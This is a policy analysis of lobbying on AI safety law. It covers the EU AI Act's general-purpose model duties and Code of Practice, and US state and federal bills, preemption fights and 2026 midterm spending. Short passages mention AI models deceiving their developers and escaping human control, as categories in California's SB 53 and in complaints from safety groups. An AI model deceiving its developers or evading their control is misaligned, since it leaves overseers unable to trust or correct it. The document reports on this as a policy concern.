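Companies responded quickly. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), members recorded 67 meetings on AI that March, more than in any other month of that year's campaign. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each had four. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", while Microsoft's ethics staff wanted voluntary commitments.

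Another group, mostly without offices in Brussels, argued for stricter rules. In April 2023, experts from organisations including the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation published a brief with over 50 institutional and individual signatories. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* sets out their requests for a broad definition of GPAI, duties during development as well as use, and no way for a developer to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. They also warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a box-ticking exercise. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, AI Now's director called for the EU to set a precedent by regulating GPAI as high-risk.

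The Parliament's final position required foundation model providers, under Article 28b, to address "reasonably foreseeable risks" to matters such as health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, rather than treating every GPAI system as high-risk. The position also required providers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted data used in training.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to company lobbying. But Benifei and Tudorache also needed votes from members who, like Voss, thought the earlier plan was too broad. The Parliament's text was still stricter than the Council's, because its duties didn't depend on a later act. Whether the companies won therefore depends on whether we compare the Parliament's text with the earlier plan or with the Council's text.

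### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

Once the trilogue began, companies sent detailed amendments to national governments. In September 2023, Google asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. That exemption would have mattered a great deal for severe risks, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally before selling it. Meta went further and sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

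European companies had more effect on the governments' positions. Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023, opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founding adviser to the company, ran the office. He also helped start the business executives' open letter of June 2023 and argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. Chun and colleagues note that President Macron openly pressed for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral.

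Germany, which had its own model developer in Aleph Alpha, increasingly supported the French position. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the dispute. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies could ignore voluntary codes and that model cards would rely on developers' own assessments. It wanted mandatory testing of models, including by outsiders.

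The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act requires most GPAI providers to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform.

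This threshold suited Mistral, which would have had to build a much larger model before the stricter duties applied automatically. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of text. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters. If it was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which is a guess, its training took 3.4 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

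Wang (2025) also traces the drafts in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. Wang concludes that EU legislators resisted the large US companies until June 2023 and gave way only when Mistral and Aleph Alpha worked through their own governments. The timing supports this, but France and Germany already wanted a European AI industry and might have taken the same position without lobbying from either company. The large US companies also wanted weaker rules, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the start-ups.

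The three governments did not get everything they wanted either, because codes became a way to show compliance with binding duties instead of replacing them.

### How much credit FLI deserves

A rival explanation for the GPAI duties is that ChatGPT made them politically unavoidable. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, told the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS that "without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI) would never have existed." Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises a 2025 interview in which he said that ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" because the Parliament's and Commission's terms were due to end in 2024. Legislators therefore added a section to an almost finished law instead of starting a separate one.

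Mazzini knows the process well, but in the same interview he proposed stopping the law or changing it substantially, so he has a reason to present the GPAI chapter as a product of panic. Zenner, who is more positive about the Act, agrees that the work was rushed. On *The Influencers*, a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells, he says that "huge time pressure" left avoidable flaws in the law.

Mazzini's explanation cannot be the full one, because the Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT came out, and governments had been negotiating GPAI duties since the spring. Some version of these duties would probably have reached the trilogue anyway. FLI's Brussels team has its best claim to influence in this earlier period, when few people outside the negotiations were paying attention to GPAI. But France also has a strong claim because it proposed the duties, and no published document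 shows that it got the idea from FLI.

ChatGPT better explains the separate chapter. The Parliament was already considering strict rules for text generators in February 2023. FLI's best-known contribution to the debate came later, on 22 March, when it released an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Leading members of the Parliament responded with a public statement calling for a global AI summit, according to SNV's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*.

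TVBS's account of Mazzini's views links FLI's letter, together with President Biden's AI order of October 2023, to the Act's stricter rules for models with systemic risk. This gives FLI some credit, but not for being in Brussels, since it could have published the letter from anywhere. The letter probably attracted more attention because millions of people had just tried ChatGPT.

Another test is to compare the law with the specific requests that *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) made to negotiators that July.

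| FLI's request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| One broad GPAI category that includes foundation models and generative AI | Yes |
| Duties in the law itself, not a later act | Yes, with details in a Code of Practice |
| No escape for providers that rule out high-risk uses | Mostly yes |
| A new EU agency to coordinate enforcement | Partly: an AI Office within the Commission |
| Assessment by an outside body | No |
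| "Know your customer" checks on businesses that use the model | No |

The FLI requests that succeeded also had other supporters. The Council already had a broad definition, and AI Now's group had also asked for one and opposed disclaimers. FLI's request for customer checks was more distinctive, and it failed even though FLI pointed out that Microsoft had proposed a version of them and OpenAI favoured them. This suggests that FLI helped a coalition more than it shaped the details. FLI could still have had an effect, because a group can strengthen a majority without adding its own wording.

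FLI may have had more influence on the ban on manipulative AI. The Commission's proposal covered only "subliminal" techniques, and Mark Brakel, who led FLI's European policy work, thought this left loopholes. By late 2022, Tudorache was pushing for a wider ban. He was already working on this before ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot explain why he took it up. The final Act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. But FLI was probably not the only group asking for a wider ban, and NEWS.am does not report who persuaded Tudorache.

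More documents could help settle the question. Corporate Europe Observatory got Google's and Microsoft's papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. A researcher could likewise request FLI's correspondence with governments that held the Council presidency, and check whether any of FLI's wording reached them before it appeared in a draft.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

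The Act gives little detail on how a provider should test a model or decide that its risks are acceptable. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Providers can choose not to sign the Code, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the Act.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts in 2024 to chair or co-chair four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing risks, reducing them, and companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 people took part, mostly online. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, with written feedback after each one.

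Several of the drafters came from AI safety research outside Brussels. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who warns of severe AI risks, chaired the group on reducing risks. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast about the Brussels Effect, was a vice-chair of the governance group. The AI Office chose them for their expertise, not because they lived near the Commission.

Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on large meetings and written comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl based on insider interviews and lobby papers, concludes that large technology companies used this access to get a much weaker Code. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. In late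 April 2025, the US government also criticised the draft in a letter to the Commission. The Commission then missed its 2 May deadline and published the final Code on 10 July.

The duties related to severe risks survived better than some others:

- **Discrimination.** The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider.
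- **Severe risks.** The final Code still requires signatories to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.
- **Targets.** The third draft dropped most of the numerical performance indicators that the second had proposed.
- **Outside evaluation.** The final Code requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, but exempts a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, or whose provider cannot find qualified evaluators.

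The last duty partly restores what FLI failed to get into the Act. The safety researchers among the chairs probably helped to protect it, since they wrote the drafts. But several large developers may simply have objected less to the parts of the Code on weapons and cyberattacks. They already had their own policies on both, so those parts required less of them than a new duty to measure discrimination would have.

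OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed even though Cédric O had argued in 2023 that the Parliament's rules would make models like Mistral's impossible to build in Europe. Either the final rules were much milder than the Parliament's, or he had exaggerated the burden.

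### The 2026 Omnibus

Pressure for delay grew before many of the Act's duties had started to apply. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for GPAI and high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission did not accept a general delay at that stage. The GPAI duties took effect on 2 August as planned. But in November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of its Digital Omnibus.

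Governments changed the Commission's proposal, and Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes the Council as moving towards a stricter text. Member states disagreed on some points, such as who should make sure that people who work with AI understand it. Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted governments and the Commission to take on some of this responsibility, while France, Spain, Belgium and Malta wanted it to stay mainly with companies. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Belgium supported the aim of a Spanish proposal for a new ban but did not want it to delay the package.

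The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

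The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on GPAI models, the rules safety advocates cared about most. The Code may explain this better than the advocates' defence of those rules. Companies complained that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, whereas GPAI providers already had a Code, and most of the leading ones had signed it. If the Code made the difference, the people who finished it did more to prevent a delay than anyone who lobbied against the Omnibus.

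### Enforcement since August 2026

The GPAI duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can order changes to a model, remove it from the EU market, or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

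As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or restricted any model under these powers. Two months is too short a period to conclude much. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, came in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms had to start complying. The Commission may also ask for information or changes privately, so companies may have made changes without being fined.

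There is still little evidence that the rules have made AI safer. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter have to write a safety framework and report to the AI Office on each model with systemic risk. Several of them already published similar documents voluntarily, so the new reports may describe work they would have done anyway. Better evidence would be a developer adding a test or delaying a release because the AI Office asked it to. We would learn more about the Act's effect from seeing the Office's exchanges with developers than from another comparison of drafts.

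### When being in Brussels helped

An unnamed parliamentary assistant told Schyns that Microsoft's office is a hundred metres from the Parliament and that its team meets people regularly, so it already has connections when a new law comes up. Assistants do much of the drafting, which makes them more useful contacts than many lobbyists realise.

The clearest example of an advantage comes from the trilogue. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft sent governments a revised position responding to a new plan to regulate models in tiers, four days before the public learned of the plan. Microsoft therefore had early access to information, though its source could have been in a national ministry rather than in Brussels. The episode is weak evidence of influence, because the negotiators were already considering special rules for the most capable models.

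For safety groups, a local office was probably most useful in 2021 and 2022. FLI could get to know the few officials working on GPAI and bring other organisations into a coalition before many others were lobbying on the subject. A group that arrived in the summer of 2023 would have competed with chief executives and national governments. Mistral arrived then and still did well, but its connections in Paris probably helped it more than its new office did.

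The Code gave outsiders more chance to contribute from a distance, because the meetings were online and the AI Office published each draft. But work on technical standards for high-risk systems favours those who can pay for the time it takes. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company may have one employee and six or seven consultants in a group.

When governments began to revise the Act, three staff in Brussels could learn which governments were undecided. But attachés take their instructions from their capitals, so the staff would have needed partners in Warsaw, Madrid or Rome to protect the law from further cuts.

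## The US case in Washington and the state capitals

California and New York have enacted binding duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate about whether Congress should override the state laws. In Washington, safety advocates have spent much of their effort trying to prevent such an override.

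The state capitals therefore seem the better place to work, although the advocates lost many of their strongest provisions there too, and some of those who did well in Sacramento worked mainly in San Francisco.

### California's vetoed bill

In California, an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea or helped draft and promote the text. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research non-profit; Economic Security California Action, which worked on state policy; and Encode, which began as a Californian student's campaign. Wiener represents San Francisco and has said that people working in AI there first raised the subject with him. The sponsors' best connection was therefore in his district, about 140 km from the capitol.

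The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In August 2024, Wiener dropped a planned state agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had requested several of these changes in a letter. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

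Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used it in high-risk settings. The sponsors had a committed author and the support of most legislators, but they had not persuaded the governor.

### Sixty submissions to an expert report

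That same month, Newsom asked three experts for advice on how California should govern AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised SB 1047. The request led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published as a draft in March 2025 and in final form on 17 June.

The final version names 24 outside reviewers of the draft. At least ten of them worked at Berkeley or Stanford, where two of the project's three leaders also worked. This suggests that professional ties to the authors helped people become reviewers more than an office in Sacramento did, although those universities also have many AI experts. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, were also reviewers.

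Everyone else could use an online form, which brought in more than 60 submissions. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The authors then made several changes:

- They strengthened their criticism of rules that rely only on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.
- They added a discussion of protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.
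- They made clear that the legal "safe harbors" they discussed were for outside researchers who test models, not for AI companies.

It is hard to tell whose comments caused these changes. Some contributors called the training compute thresholds necessary, others wanted them dismissed more firmly, and the final text moved towards the second group. But Bommasani and colleagues attribute their revisions to the comments, their own further review and the pace of change in AI, without saying which of these led to which change. They also summarise the comments without naming contributors, so a researcher could match the changes only to submissions that contributors published themselves.

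### SB 53 and the missing audits

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined this time by the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill in September.

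The timing suggests that the report influenced SB 53. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the law has all three. SB 1047 already had versions of these measures, so the report was not their source, but it plausibly made them easier for Newsom to accept because he had commissioned it. He may also have accepted them because Wiener had removed the parts that companies disliked most.

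The law also departs from the report on company size. It applies its heaviest duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Bommasani and colleagues accepted training compute as an initial filter but cautioned against general measures of a company's size.

The provisions that legislators removed from SB 53 before the final vote included a yearly outside audit, which the July version would have required from 2030. The table tracks this and other provisions across the main state bills.

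| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, in most cases | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
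| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is little evidence so far that it has made AI safer. The largest developers had already published safety frameworks, and the law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers. In September 2026, safety groups still complained that companies had not been fully open about models escaping human control.

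### Laws for auditors

California took up audits again in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the first with support from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the second, and told CBS News that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

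The laws regulate who may audit AI systems, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, but they do not require any developer to hire an auditor. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register, stay independent of the client and keep records for ten years. Auditors can also apply for a higher, state-approved status. A developer's main incentive to use one is that an audit can reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

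OpenAI supported both bills, but BSA, the software trade association that had fought the EU's rules for general-purpose models, opposed them. It argued that a separate set of Californian rules would fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing.

Legislators proposed both bills in 2025, so the AI security incidents of summer 2026 cannot explain why they did so. The incidents may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, but they better explain the executive order he issued on 18 September, nine days after signing. The order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that it also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

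### New York and other states

Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act. Groups such as Encode campaigned for it, but Bores is a former computer engineer who knew the subject well, so his own views explain the bill's existence better than lobbying does.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating large changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the new wording came from California's SB 53, so the groups behind that law affected New York's text whether or not they had anyone in Albany. But the duties Hochul borrowed from California were weaker than those New York's legislature had passed.

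Illinois legislators have worked on similar ideas. Bommasani and colleagues mention a bill there that combined published safety protocols with yearly third-party audits. SB 315 was part of the debate that followed. Anthropic and OpenAI have split over AI bills in Illinois, which helps advocates there because a legislator who votes for stricter rules can point to a leading developer that agrees.

Utah's HB 286 failed even though it had a committed author. Republican representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google sales manager, wanted large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. Then on 12 February 2026, the White House sent a state Senate leader a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill went no further (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The White House could stop the bill from Washington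 because it had authority over the party that controlled the state legislature.

The defeat did not hurt Fiefia with voters. In June, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thought the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Industry opposition in a state capital is not always decisive. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed an AI bill at a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he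 signed it.

### Attempts to override the states

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

Safety advocates opposed both attempts, but so did many people with more political influence. Attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Child safety groups and musicians' representatives also feared losing state protections. The 99 to 1 vote is poor evidence of any one group's influence, because the result would hardly have changed without that group.

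President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a light national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, says the Commission has no power to preempt state law.

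The most serious attempt at a statute is a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Each new version has narrowed the bill's effect on state laws.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting |
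| 19 November | Trahan's outline of a new version | State laws more protective than the federal one survive |

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze on state laws.

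Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised another letter from more than 130 organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and an environmental charity. The signatories wanted Congress to reject the bill rather than narrow it. They argued that states were the only enforcers protecting the public and had taken care to keep their laws consistent, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

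The July version preserved state rules on consumer protection and minors, among other subjects, and applied only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. This is consistent with the protests having worked, but Obernolte and Trahan also needed cosponsors from both parties, and a shorter bill about severe risks was easier to support than a broad 269-page one. The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two committees on the day it was introduced.

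The bill also offers some evidence that ideas travel from the states to Washington. According to BillTrack50, it would have licensed "independent verification organizations" continually assess the largest developers. California's SB 813 uses the same unusual term, and Fathom promotes the idea. Both sets of drafters could have taken it from Fathom's published proposals without meeting anyone.

Trahan's November change came closest to what safety groups wanted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to it. Trahan's party had won control of Congress 16 days earlier, which is a simpler explanation for the change than a letter from months before. Trahan has not released the full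 text, and the bill lapses when the new Congress starts in January 2027, so she will have to reintroduce it.

### Senate talks and a voluntary accord

Senators worked on a separate bill. On 10 September 2026, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that members of both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. Six days later, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group), they asked for three things:

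- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent audits of advanced models should be mandatory.
- Federal law should set a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

The signatories included three groups that had worked on the Californian bills: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Bores signed as an individual. So the same people were working at both levels of government, and the state laws gave them something concrete to defend. Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, which made the coalition broader than the AI safety movement.

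None of the three requests had become law by early December. Instead, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the Associated Press reported. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The part of the accord about auditors resembles the coalition's second request, but leading developers had already made voluntary promises of openness before the coalition sent its letter. The letter also said that such promises provide only as much openness as the companies allow. If advocates influenced the accord at all, they got it to cover the subject they wanted but not to impose an obligation.

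Nvidia's experience shows how much access to the president can achieve. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by chief executive Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. A safety charity could not get the same result just by working near the White House. Nvidia's gain was not secure either. After allegations in late 2026 that an Nvidia customer had helped restricted chips reach China, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding stricter export limits to the defence bill.

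### Spending on elections

People can also try to influence AI law by helping candidates win or lose elections, which they can do without being near officials. A super PAC can take donations from anywhere in the country and buy advertisements in any district.

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, launched a few months later to oppose it. Its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit but stipulated that the money not be spent on elections.

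The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

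Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, to show how misleading such rates can be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that AI super PACs had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

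The most expensive fight was over Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked his AI law, his past work for the data company Palantir and other things. Bores warned that the campaign would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

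Super PACs that favoured AI safety spent even more to support Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts their total at over $19 million, including more than $13 million from Public First's network, while NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June by 39% to 35%, with most votes counted.

Bores's defeat can't be attributed to the industry's money. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Governor Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who gave at least $10 million. The prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and 31% by the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by bringing national attention, although his own supporters' spending could also explain the rise. Outspending an opponent by more than two to one was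 not enough to win the race.

The race also hurt Leading the Future. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the group's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it. If the group aimed to frighten other legislators, the autumn results were discouraging. Voters elected Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a leading author of Colorado's 2024 AI law, to the House of Representatives, both with Public First's help. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

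But both men are Democrats, and 2026 was an exceptionally good year for their party. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost. Many voters were angry about data centres, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who used that anger to unseat Republicans in Ohio and Wisconsin. Some safety-minded candidates would have won without a super PAC's support.

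A donation also does not ensure that the winner votes as the donor hopes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulation. Lasher, whom Leading the Future's campaign had helped, said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, which makes broad preemption much less likely. A strong federal safety law will still be difficult to pass because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto it.

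Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This gives legislators a reason to act, but concerns about data centres have more to do with electricity bills and land than with severe AI risks. An advocate may therefore find that congressional offices want to pass an AI bill but are less interested in including the safety testing she cares about.

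She will also have more offices to approach. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and help Congress respond when AI systems fail. Party leaders have not decided whether a special committee on AI should take over part of the work, and some incoming committee chairs oppose the idea because it would reduce their power. The outcome will determine whose staff write the first drafts, and people based in Washington can follow such disputes more easily.

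Congress can still pass complicated bills. On 1 December, it sent the president a large reform of environmental permitting, as Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes. But senior members of two Senate committees had negotiated that bill throughout the two-year Congress, and Trump strongly supported it, while a federal AI safety law does not have that level of support from the White House.

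### Four explanations for the state laws

SB 1047 and SB 53 make a useful comparison because they had the same author, went to the same governor and shared two of their three sponsors. The groups were about as close to California's legislature in 2024 as in 2025, so their local presence cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Their presence may still have been necessary for both bills, since Wiener might have had no bill to revise without the sponsors.

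Company support fits the difference better. Most large developers opposed SB 1047, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI supported the auditing laws, and both companies spoke favourably of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. But a company may support a bill because lawmakers have already removed the provisions it disliked. The endorsement is then partly a result of the weaker text, not a separate cause of the law.

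The table compares how well each explanation fits the main outcomes.

| Outcome | Local presence | Public incidents | Company support | Legislators' own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | May have helped, but was also there for the vetoed bill | Weak | Strong, after cuts | Strong for Wiener, less clear for Newsom |
| RAISE Act | Weak evidence | Weak | Moderate, after cuts | Strong for Bores, but Hochul weakened the bill |
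| Auditing laws of 2026 | Unclear | May explain the signatures, not the bills | OpenAI for, BSA against | Strong |
| Senate vote of 99 to 1 | Weak, given the many opponents | Weak | None: much of the industry wanted preemption | Strong, because of states' rights and child safety |
| Trahan's November outline | Possible | Possible | Weak | Strong after the election |

Legislators' own views appear in every row of the table, as the theory of legislative subsidy would predict. Wiener, Bores and Fiefia all wanted to regulate AI and wrote bills on the subject. Advocates could supply drafting and evidence, but the three legislators chose to put their time and reputations into the bills, and might have done so without help.

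Public incidents explain only part of US AI law. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act predate the incidents of 2026, which led to an executive order in California within weeks but to a voluntary accord in Washington. Incidents seem to speed up action on ideas that officials are already considering, so advocates have reason to prepare a draft before an incident occurs.

### Choosing where to work

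The states have a better record than Washington for advocates who want binding rules soon. One determined state legislator can carry a bill, legislators have few staff, and a state like California has authority over many of the leading developers. Washington also has more lobbyists, though safety donors have tried to get around this by paying for fellows in congressional offices.

Advocates choosing a state should consider its governor as much as its legislature. Newsom and Hochul decided how strong the California and New York laws would be, after others had worked on them for months. A group that devotes all its resources to the sponsor's office may have none left for the governor's staff. Advocates should also consider whether the state's ruling party takes direction from the White House, as Utah's experience suggests.

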